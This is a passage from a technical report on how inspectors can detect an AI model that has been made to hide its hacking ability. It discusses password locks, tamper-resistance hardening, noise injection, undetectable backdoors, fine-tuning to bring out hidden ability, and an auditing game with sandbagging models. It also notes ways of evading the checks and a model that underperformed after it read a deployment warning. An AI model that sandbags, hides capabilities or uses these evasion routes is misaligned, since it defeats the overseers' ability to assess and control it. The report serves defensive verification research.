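This calculation doesn't use compute, so state A cannot evade it by declaring a smaller training run. However, it misses a substitute that is equally weak at everything. State A could also make the hole shallower by weakening the model's programming along with its hacking, but the general score would then start to fall, making the loss easier to detect through the comparison with compute.

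How far a score must fall below the index's prediction to be meaningful depends on how well the index predicts individual benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found that it explained 71% of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Much of the remaining variation seems to come from specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. It would therefore be better to compare a model's hacking scores with its programming scores than with its overall score. Epoch AI's *Overview* mentions a separate score for software engineering, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the single scale into four, one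 of which measures the ability to act as an agent.

The tests also need to be hard enough that the model doesn't score near the top. In a rough calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* finds that a score of 50% on a very difficult mathematics test would place a model at 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, plus or minus 4. Near the top of a test, a large change in ability makes only a small change in the score, so an owner could remove a good deal of skill without the inspectors noticing.

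### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. From the declared compute, date and type, State B predicts that the model will score 150 on the index, with a standard error of 5. The model scores 138, which is 2.4 standard errors below the prediction. If honest models' scores are normally distributed around the prediction, about 0.8% of honest models would score this low or lower.

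It does not follow that state A is 99.2% likely to be cheating. That also depends on how likely cheating was beforehand, and on how often a cheat would leave such a gap. Suppose state B puts the first at 5% and the second at 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cheating is now

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.008) ≈ 79%

The next table keeps the 12-point gap and the 60%, and changes the other two assumptions.

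| Standard error of the prediction | 1% prior | 5% prior | 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 points | 43% | 79% | 95% |
| 8 points | 8% | 32% | 69% |
| 10 points | 5% | 22% | 57% |

Raising the standard error from 5 to 8 reduces a strong suspicion to a one-in-three chance. The Llama 2 and Phi-4 figures suggest that 8 is not pessimistic for predictions about another developer's model. Even if both do the arithmetic correctly, an official who already distrusts state A will treat the same test result as near proof, while one who trusts it will see even odds or less.

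The 60% is even harder to defend, because state A knows about the check and chooses how to cheat. If only 10% of cheats would leave a gap this large, the 79% probability of cheating drops to 39%. A model that scores as predicted would also be less reassuring to state B. Under the original assumptions, finding no such gap lowers the probability of cheating from 5% to about 2%, but if cheats usually avoid leaving one, the probability stays close to 5%.

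It would help if both states agreed on the prediction formula and the threshold for flagging a model before anyone tests it, much as Ruan and colleagues published their predictions in advance. State B could not then adjust the prediction to fit its suspicions, and state A would have fewer grounds to dispute the result.

### Honest models that fall short

The 0.8% figure assumes that large honest failures are as rare as a normal distribution implies, which is doubtful. Falcon-180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, used more than four times the compute of the largest Llama 2, which had come out seven weeks earlier. Extending the Llama 2 line to that compute predicts an index score of about 123, but Falcon-180B scores 111.7, roughly the same 12-point shortfall as in the example. Its uncertainty range is wide, but weaker data or a less efficient recipe would be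 enough to explain the gap. Training runs can also go wrong partway through. If 3% of honest models fell this far short instead of 0.8%, the probability of cheating in the example would be 51%.

Specialization can produce even larger gaps. DeepSeek Coder 33B and Yi-34B came out on the same day in November 2023 and are almost the same size, but the general-purpose Yi-34B scores 117.0 and DeepSeek Coder, a programming model, scores only 95.6. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A specialized model should at least be easy to recognize because it will do well at something, so State A would have trouble presenting a model that is mediocre at everything as a specialist.

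A developer can deliberately limit a model's hacking ability and still be honest about it. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the Kimi K3 model that the British and American institutes had tested in July. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company had found hacking material in its mid-training data, used between pretraining and post-training, and in its reinforcement-learning tasks, and had removed it from both while keeping the general programming material. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

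An inspector would probably not have noticed this hole. If Moonshot's test were as noisy as the hypothetical one above, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, a score of 81.0% would be only 1.6 standard deviations below the expected 90.5%. Moonshot can see the effect clearly because it trained both versions, but State B can compare the submitted copy only with a prediction.

The case also shows state B roughly how much filtering can lower a model's hacking ability. The developer set out to reduce hacking ability and kept programming ability intact, but the model lost only 9.5 points and was still very good at hacking. If state A's model programs as well as the leading models but scores 10% on hacking, "we filtered the data" is not an adequate explanation by itself. It might still be true, because O'Brien and colleagues got much larger effects in biology by also filtering pretraining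 data. But filtering on that scale requires a separate training run, and state A should be able to show that the run took place.

### Declaring less compute than the model used

State A can hide a general shortfall by under-declaring its training compute, which lowers the predicted score. It has another reason to do so if the agreement limits the size of training runs. On the Llama 2 line, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 15 points, so hiding a 12-point gap would mean declaring only about a sixth of the real amount. The relationship may be different for today's models, but a small understatement is unlikely to be enough.

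Inspectors can count a model's weights, which limits how far its owner can plausibly understate the training compute. Training compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, so with *N* known, declaring less compute means declaring less training text. (For models that use only part of their weights for each token, *N* counts only that part.) If an owner trained a model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens but declared a sixth of the compute, it would have to claim about 330 billion tokens, an oddly small amount for a model that size. Checking the claimed figure properly requires training records.

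Smaller discrepancies can arise honestly. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have taken 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Repeated calculations don't improve the model, so using the larger figure would make the prediction too high. But an owner could also do 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of useful training and falsely claim that a third of them were repetition. On the Llama 2 line, the undeclared training would gain the owner less than 3 points.

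State A has more room to conceal training by leaving it out of the declaration. Ruan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both measure only pretraining compute, but post-training also adds ability. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scores 139.7 on the index, against 133.1 for V3. If state A declares only the pretraining, the inspectors may predict a score like V3's when they should expect one like R1's. The agreement would need to require figures for every stage of training, and for any other model whose answers served as training data.

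### Acting on a flag

If a model is flagged, the inspectors should first recheck their own tests. Qi and colleagues found with an early TAR model that putting the questions in the wrong format can produce an apparent large shortfall. If the shortfall remains, state A should have a chance to explain it, and a good explanation is specific enough to check. For instance, if state A says a training run failed, there should be logs of the failure, and if it says the model is specialized, the model should do well in some field.

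If the model falls short only in hacking, the inspectors have reason to fine-tune it on hacking and to spend more on this than they had planned. If it falls short in general, state A may have submitted a substitute. Fine-tuning cannot expose a substitute, so state B should instead find out whether state A uses a better model at home. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this through staff interviews, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. They expect that powerful models in wide economic use would often be noticeable from outside, but that use in AI development or cyber operations may be difficult to detect. The agreement between A and B is about cyber operations.

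## Looking for signs of hardening in the weights and in how the model trains

Before state B commits much data and computing time to fine-tuning, its inspectors can check whether state A has hardened the copy against it. Most of the checks need only the weights, some sample text and a few hundred training steps. Singular values, curvature and short training runs could reveal hardening. Adding random noise to the weights could reveal a hidden skill, whether or not state A has hardened the copy. Comparing the copy's internal activity with that of an earlier version could reveal what state A trained it on.

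### Singular values and related models

SpecDef should be the easiest kind of hardening to spot. Rosati and colleagues found no singular value above about 15 in an ordinary Llama 3 model or in versions hardened by TAR and similar methods. If SpecDef multiplies a value of 15 by 10,000, the result is 150,000. The canceling layer beside the matrix is also visible in the model's layout. The inspectors only have to decompose each matrix, which takes a second or two per layer.

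Rosati and colleagues think a stealthier version may be possible. Moderate stretching compounds across layers, so the inspectors should also look for singular values that are only several times too large but occur throughout the model. Some excess must remain because, under the team's theorem, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. A normal set of singular values is therefore evidence against this kind of hardening, but it doesn't help rule out TAR or RepNoise.

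If state B has a related model, such as the version from before post-training, the inspectors can subtract its weights from the submitted ones. Suppose state A added a lock with a rank-16 LoRA correction and then merged it into the weights. The difference between the two versions of a 4,096 by 4,096 table would have at most 16 nonzero singular values, whereas ordinary training of all the weights would usually produce thousands. From that pattern, the inspectors could tell that someone made a small, separate edit and which layers it changed, but not why, since developers use LoRA for many harmless purposes. Any later training of all the weights would make the pattern harder to detect.

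Comparison with a related model can also reveal small side effects. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Kuo and colleagues measured scores of 68.0% for an undefended version of Llama 3.1, 63.0% after hardening with SEAM and 47.4% after TAR. Hardening with SEAM also raised the share of harmless instructions that the model refused from 0.1% to 2.6%. The error in predicting a score from training compute would hide SEAM's five-point loss. Comparison with the earlier version's score would reveal it, although post-training without hardening can also lower a model's score by a few points.

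### Curvature and opposed gradients

The inspectors can find a model's largest curvature without computing the full Hessian *H*. They start with a random direction *v* and repeat

*v* ← *Hv* / ‖*Hv*‖

estimating *Hv* from two gradients, as SEAM does. The direction settles on the one with the largest curvature, which is then *λ* = *v*<sup>T</sup>*Hv*. Rosati and colleagues confirmed on real networks that *λ* rises as they enlarge the singular values.

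But a large *λ* may reflect only how the weights are scaled, as in the earlier example with two weights. Sharpness, the largest rise in error when the weights move a short distance *ρ*, has the same weakness because it is roughly ½*ρ*²*λ* at a point where training has converged. A model that was never hardened could also be sharp because of an unusual design, so the inspectors would need values from comparable models before calling a result abnormal.

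TAR probably leaves the opposite trace. If it works by making the loss flat in the directions that forbidden training would take, then *λ* would look normal, and the inspectors would have to measure the curvature along the gradient *g* for hacking examples:

*g*<sup>T</sup>*Hg* / ‖*g*‖²

A value far below the value for ordinary programming examples would fit the theory. Rosati and colleagues inferred the flatness from how the models trained rather than measuring it this way.

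The evidence comes from an experiment that inspectors could repeat. It applied SpecDef to 20 layers of each hardened model, with a multiplier of only 10, which sharpens the curvature without making training collapse. A RepNoise model that had not reached 60% on hazardous biology questions after 510 fine-tuning steps got there in about 26 after the change. TAR improved less reliably, averaging 51% after the change, with at least one run breaking down. But an undefended model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20. Faster training after sharpening is therefore normal, and only a much larger gain than in an ordinary model would suggest hardening.

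SEAM should leave a clearer trace, because it trains the model so that its gradient on harmful examples opposes its gradient on benign ones. The inspectors can compute both gradients and take the cosine between them. They would first have to measure this cosine in safety-trained models that haven't been hardened, because ordinary refusal training might also make some gradients oppose each other. Comparing the cosine with chance would not be enough, since real gradients are not random directions. Two random directions among 7 billion weights would have a cosine of around 0.00001, so even −0.1 would be far from chance.

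State A could not remove this sign without losing the effect, because the damage comes from the opposed gradients. But the gradients might become opposed only after some training, so the inspectors should keep measuring the cosine during a run.

### Short training runs

A probing run is a short fine-tuning run that tests how the model responds to training. The inspectors watch for stalls, sudden rises in error and loss of general ability. Rosati and colleagues ran such tests on suppressed and hardened models at several learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps each model took to reach 60% on hazardous biology questions.

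| Model | Rate 10<sup>−6</sup> | Rate 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | Rate 10<sup>−5</sup> | Rate 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (knowledge suppressed, not hardened) | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | Not reported | Not reported | Not within 510 | 126 |
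| SpecDef added to ELM | Broke down by 10 | Broke down by 10 | Broke down by 10 | Broke down by 10 |

SpecDef is unmistakable here. TAR is detectable if inspectors have something to compare it with, since it took three to four times as many steps as ELM at the middle learning rates and barely changed at the lowest. RepNoise looks abnormal only at the lowest rate, so an inspector who tried a single ordinary rate would have missed it.

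The filtered model was the slowest of those that could still learn, although nobody had hardened it against fine-tuning. It was slow because it had never seen the material. A model that lacks a hacking skill could learn slowly for the same reason, so state B can't tell from slow learning whether a model has a hidden skill or lacks it. The comparison with Llama is imperfect, though, because the filtered model has a different design and even its unfiltered counterpart learned little at learning rates below 10<sup>−5</sup>.

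The filtered model's 126 steps are far fewer than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported for their strongest attack. Rosati and colleagues used a different attack and also got past the stall at 10<sup>−5</sup> in about 200 steps by averaging each update over more examples. A stall may therefore result from poor settings even when the model lacks the knowledge.

The size of the gradients is another clue. Qi and colleagues saw very large gradients at the start of attacks on TAR, and Rosati and colleagues often saw the same with other methods. In runs where RepNoise and two similar defenses withstood the attack, the gradients then became very small and the error stopped falling.

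A model hardened with SEAM should lose much of its general ability when inspectors train it on forbidden material, but not when they train it on harmless material. To test for this, they would need paired runs at the same learning rates, one on hacking examples and one on ordinary programming examples of similar length and format. They should run the same pairs on an unhardened model of similar ability, because too high a learning rate can wreck any model. If the suspect model collapses only on the hacking examples, and does so at several moderate learning rates, that would be strong evidence that something in it reacts to that subject.

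### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed testing for deliberate underperformance by making small random changes to a model's weights, which requires no training examples. These changes should lower the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can, or leave it about the same. If the model is sandbagging, they may disrupt whatever makes it fail before they destroy the skill, and its score then rises.

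They drew each change from a normal distribution and increased its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred steps. They did this with five sets of random numbers and recorded the improvement ratio

*φ* = *m* / *b*

where *b* is the score without noise and *m* is the best score with it. Most of their models were merely following a prompt that told them to do badly. For these, *φ* ranged from 1.18 to 10.3, compared with 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models under a normal prompt. A simple classifier that saw only *φ* identified the underperforming models with 96.2% accuracy, even when the team tested it on models it had not seen in training.

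Two of the models were password-locked. A version of DeepSeek with 7 billion weights, locked on school mathematics, had a ratio of 5.0 without the password and 1.0 with it. A Mistral model of the same size, locked on questions about hazardous knowledge, had a ratio of 3.12 without the password and 1.01 with it. In another test, Mistral Large found a note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems, while two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

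A later test on locked models gave much weaker results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports an exercise in which one team built models that hid abilities and another team tried to identify those models. Two of them were password-locked versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. After the exercise, the researchers added noise to both. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models held back and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. Scores often rose even when the researchers supplied the password. Models they had only prompted to underperform still gave ratios of about 2.

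The method therefore seems to work much better against an instruction in the prompt than against a lock in the weights, which is what state A would use. It isn't clear why Tice and colleagues' two locked models were so much easier to unlock. They were a tenth the size of the later team's models, and the later team trained one of its models to match the full probabilities that a weaker model assigned to each next token, which may have made the lock harder to remove. Neither team tested a model hardened against fine-tuning.

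Chance can also raise the ratio, because the method keeps the best of many scores. Suppose a model with no hidden ability gets 50% on a test of 100 questions, so chance moves its score by about 5 points. The best of 20 independent attempts would average about 59%, a ratio of 1.19. The inspectors can correct for this by rerunning the best noisy version on new questions.

The number of evaluations is another problem for state B. Testing a hundred noise levels with five sets of random numbers each takes 500 evaluations, which is manageable for multiple-choice questions but difficult for simulated network attacks that each take hours. Tice and colleagues also caution that noise may break harder skills before it breaks the mechanism that hides them.

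A large, repeatable rise in the score would still be valuable, because random noise is very unlikely to give a model hacking skills it lacked. State B would have a lower bound on the model's hacking ability, and state A could not attribute the result to the inspectors' training data. If the score doesn't rise, the inspectors have learned very little.

### Traces of earlier fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change how it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after such fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens and looked up which words it resembled. They then added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote. This made a model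 trained on false facts about baking include cake recipes in unrelated answers.

The team gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained one, so the inspectors may not need the version from just before a lock was added.

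But they need an earlier version of the model, which state A may refuse to hand over. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace after broad chat training. When they mixed the fine-tuning text with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent on average identified only the general subject. State A would have an innocent reason to mix in unrelated text, since this helps a model keep its other abilities.

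Even if the inspectors found traces of hacking material, they wouldn't know what the training was for. State A could have used examples of hacking to lock the skill, to teach the model to refuse, or to improve its ability to defend networks.

In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained small models to fail mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned an audit. A probe perfectly separated one of these models from its base model, but it had learned to recognize fine-tuning, so it also flagged 99% of the examples from models with harmless fine-tuning. When the team trained a probe to distinguish audit-failing models from honest models with matching fine-tuning, it met their standard in only one of five tests on new training runs.

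### Honest models with the same signs

Most developers train their models to refuse help with cyberattacks, so state B will often see signs of deliberate training on the forbidden subject even in an honest submission.

| Sign | Possible honest cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Some singular values thousands of times too large, with a canceling layer | None that is obvious | Multiply the matrices together and fine-tune again |
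| Large gradients or an early breakdown | Steps too large, or an unfamiliar format | Smaller steps; the same run on harmless examples |
| A stall on hacking examples | The model never learned the subject | More examples and higher rates; a model known to lack the skill |
| Opposed gradients | Refusal training | The same measurement on honest models trained to refuse |
| A higher score with added noise | Chance, or a poor prompt in the original test | New questions and better prompts |
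| Traces of hacking material | Refusal training or defensive security work | Training records |

A sign of hardening is stronger evidence when fewer honest models show it. Suppose state B thinks there is a 5% chance that a submission is hardened, and that a given sign appears in 90% of hardened models. Finding the sign raises that chance to only about 7% if 60% of honest models also show it, but to about 83% if 1% do. The inspectors can't tell how common the sign is in honest models without testing many of them.

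### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether inspectors can tell hardened models from ordinary ones. The closest study is the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, who wanted to know how the defenses work and did not measure how often an inspector would be wrong.

A proper experiment would start with several base models from different developers. One team would make locked copies of each model, copies that are both locked and hardened by various methods, and honest controls. Some controls should have ordinary refusal training, and others should really lack the skill because the researchers filtered the training data. Each hardened copy would also need an honest twin, trained from the same starting weights on the same prompts, with the same settings and number of steps. The twin would learn to give good answers, so that the main difference between the two is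 the hiding.

A second team would run the tests in this section and label each model without knowing which copies are which. It should set its thresholds on one group of models and then apply them to models from other base models, hardening methods and training runs, because Soopal and colleagues' probe shows that a test can work perfectly on one training run and fail on the next. The teams should also run the experiment both with and without access to an earlier version of each model.

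The number of models matters more than the number of questions put to each one. If a test really flags 5% of honest models, the chance that it passes 59 of them in a row is

0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 5%

so the researchers would need about 59 honest models, with no false alarms, to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. They would then have to let the first team study the results and try again, because state A would probably know which tests the inspectors use.

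### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a test that did well in this experiment might fail against an owner with a better method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some kinds of model, the owner can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A backdoor here is a secret way to alter any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. If *h* is an honestly trained model and *h*′ is one with a backdoor, "undetectable" means that for every efficient test *D*, the difference

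|Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. A test that says "backdoor" for *h*′ will then say it almost equally often for *h*.

One of their constructions works for any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If an input contains a valid signature, the altered model changes its answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. That guarantee applies only to testers who can only query the model. State B's inspectors also have the weights, so they might notice the part that checks signatures.

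The stronger result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for random Fourier features, a method in which random numbers fix the first layer and training adjusts only the rest, and for a similar network with one hidden layer. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but picks the "random" numbers so that they hide a key. Finding the backdoor would require solving problems, such as certain lattice problems, that the proofs assume no efficient algorithm can solve.

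This proof does not cover modern language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. The theorem also concerns a classifier with two possible answers, where the backdoor only has to flip the answer. State A would have to hide a whole skill, and the theorem doesn't show that weights containing such a skill can be made to look like those of a model without it. The theorem also doesn't deal with hardening in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoors survive further training by gradient descent, but they left open whether the backdoors hidden from someone with the weights can survive it too.

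Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on what ordinary training can hide. If the rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor enters the model only through the labels on its training examples, any training procedure that installs the rule must learn it from those examples. An inspector with as many labeled examples from the same source could therefore run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor of this kind that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

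Greenblatt and colleagues' password locks seem to fit this description, because the password determines which training prompts get strong answers. But state B has no examples containing the password, and Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a rule from examples, not discovering that one exists. The result also doesn't apply if the owner writes the rule directly into the weights or manipulates the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did. State A could do either, because it controls every part of its own training.

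Because detection may be impossible in some cases, Goldwasser and colleagues call for ways to neutralize backdoors without finding them first. For state B, that means fine-tuning the submitted copy on hacking even if no test in this section finds signs of hardening.

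## Bringing out hidden capabilities by fine-tuning

If state B's inspectors have records of successful hacking attacks, they can fine-tune the submitted copy to imitate them. If they have good records only for related skills, or only records of clumsy attacks, they can train on those and see whether the effect carries over to skilled hacking. If they have no records but can recognize a successful attack, they can use reinforcement learning. They can also change the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

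| Method | What the inspectors need | Where it has fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations of the task | One or a few good examples; hundreds for multiple-choice questions | Honest models sometimes improve too |
| Demonstrations of related tasks | Good examples from a neighboring skill | Locks that hide a single skill |
| Weak demonstrations | Examples from a weaker model or a less skilled person | The model stops short of its full ability |
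| Reinforcement learning | Many tasks and a reliable way to score attempts | Models that almost never succeed |
| Changing internal activity | Control of the software, and usually examples of the model performing honestly | Without the password, there may be nothing honest to copy |

Researchers have tried all five methods on models with hidden abilities. Most of these models were password-locked, because the password lets researchers confirm that the ability is there. Few were also hardened against fine-tuning, so the results mainly show how well each method works when the lock is the only obstacle.

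### Good demonstrations of the task itself

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on correct answers, repeating the same few examples many times. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorize, whereas a whole program gives the model a detailed example of how it should behave. This is good news for state B, because an attack on a network is a very long answer, made up of commands and the reasoning between them.

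The exception among the long-answer tasks was explaining errors in code. Models locked on this task improved quickly but never regained the level they showed with the password. They had learned the skill through a form of reinforcement learning, which had made their explanations better than the reference explanations now used as demonstrations. When the team instead used answers from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate, the locked model recovered almost all of its performance on all four tasks. A correct demonstration can still be hard for a particular model to learn from. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises a related concern that training reasoning models on another model's demonstrations might harm their distinctive ways of working through a problem.

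These locks may also have been unusually easy to open because, shortly before locking each model, the team had trained it to do the task well. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million weights, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to open as locks added afterward, though the number was still small. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a developer trying to deceive auditors might add protection against fine-tuning, which their models did not have.

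Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on 65 versions of Llama 3 with suppressed biology knowledge, using at most 128 fine-tuning examples per model. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of the 65. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning is the better tool overall, but the five exceptions are a reason to keep looking for good prompts too.

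The suppressed knowledge often came back well before the 16th training step. For six of the eight removal methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised a TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points. As usual, TAR also reduced the model's general ability.

### Related tasks and weaker demonstrations

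State B might have many demonstrations of one kind of attack and none of another. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a similar situation by unlocking models with examples from only part of the locked subject. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one topic, or from one level of difficulty, restored performance on the others. This usually worked even when each part had its own password. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered both after training on either one. Recovery of multiple-choice knowledge was less predictable and depended on the subject the examples came from.

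In all of these cases, the training examples came from something the model was also hiding. Training on a subject that played no part in building the lock was not very effective. If state A has locked only hacking, the model already does ordinary programming at full strength, and training it on demonstrations of ordinary programming may have no effect on the lock. Hardening can make unrelated training even less effective. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lock combined with tamper-resistance training held up against training on unrelated material, though it treats training on the task itself as a much stronger attack.

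Another kind of indirect training teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, in the hope that it will also stop underperforming. Earlier studies had some success with this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the models soon stopped refusing, but their scores on most tests fell.

Demonstrations can also come from the right task but be of poor quality. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they could with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. It may be hard for a strong model to copy a weaker one's mistakes exactly, so some of its own knowledge shows through. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for hacking and weapons-related abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think such a test supports a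 weaker conclusion than one with good demonstrations.

### Rewarding success

The simplest form of reinforcement learning that Greenblatt and colleagues tried was expert iteration. In each round, a model made 640 attempts, a program scored them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the best 64. After 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts, the models had recovered most of their hidden ability to write programs and explain errors.

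Reinforcement learning worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at it. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that the model actually produces. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 47% chance of producing at least one success in a round of 640. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is below 1%, and most of the training teaches the model to copy failures.

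Hacking suits this method in one respect, because a program can check whether an attacker has got into a test network. Inspectors can also reward partial progress. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and rewarding each completed step would let a model start learning long before it could finish such an attack. Greenblatt and colleagues found that finer-grained scores sped up training somewhat but didn't change the overall results.

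Weak demonstrations and reinforcement learning work better together than either does alone. Training on the demonstrations gets the model to succeed on some attempts, and reinforcement learning can then make it perform better than the people or models that supplied them. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high scores in fewer steps this way. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method by Ryd and colleagues (2026) that also fine-tunes on weak demonstrations before applying reinforcement learning.

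The combination could fail if the model can tell training from ordinary use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes how a model might perform well on tasks that look like training, for example because the answers are easy to check, but still underperform elsewhere. State B's best protection is to make the training and test tasks look alike. A model could also fail so consistently that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that some locked models resisted reinforcement learning in this way, but that training on demonstrations quickly restored their hidden capabilities.

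### An auditing game with five models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2025) tested how well evaluators would do without that knowledge. A red team prepared five models. A blue team received the weights and had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The blue team also had an honest model for comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model. It had 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed.

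| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A 70-billion-weight Llama that imitated an 8-billion-weight one on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | The same Llama, hiding ability only on hacking puzzles | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
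| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Honest; the 8-billion-weight Llama padded with layers that do nothing | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

Without training, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It read transcripts of the tests and tried many prompts, including Bible verses, to see which models improved by a suspicious amount. But honest models improved too, each with different prompts, so the team could not reliably tell what a normal improvement looked like. The red team had also given Maple and Baobab odd habits that made them look suspicious. The blue team suspected Yew because it expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size. Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a real weaker model, and the blue team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

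Probes trained to recognize deception did point the other way, giving high readings on Cedar across many tests. But similar probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to change its verdict. The team's probabilities likely overstate how sure it was, since the rules rewarded confident answers.

Once training was allowed, the team repeatedly fine-tuned each model except Yew on a single correct answer to a test question, written by a more capable Claude model. It had no time to train Yew. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, to above the level it reached with its password. Maple improved little, and the team became less suspicious of it. The team was right about two of the five models, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes as worse than chance.

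The team's mistake with Oak matters most for state B, because Oak hid a hacking skill and nothing else. The team had correctly suspected Oak before training, when some prompts raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 8 percentage points. It then trained Oak on reasoning and programming, saw no improvement on the hacking puzzles, and took this as a sign of honesty. It ran out of time before it could train any model on the puzzles. When the researchers did so after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Cedar, which hid many abilities, had improved after training on other tasks. For example, a science demonstration raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. An inspector who tried training on other tasks only with models like Cedar would have badly overestimated how well it reveals hidden abilities.

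Oak also shows that a password can be an unremarkable detail. It performed well on the puzzles only if the descriptions of its tools were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. State B's inspectors are unlikely to think of trying this, but fine-tuning on their demonstrations can unlock the capability without the password.

The game had only two sandbaggers, both made from the same model, and one blue team, so we can't estimate an error rate from it. The red team also hadn't hardened its models against fine-tuning. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the blue team accused no honest models and caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts. The results probably differed largely because of the odd habits and because the sandbaggers in the later game imitated weaker models more closely.

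### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

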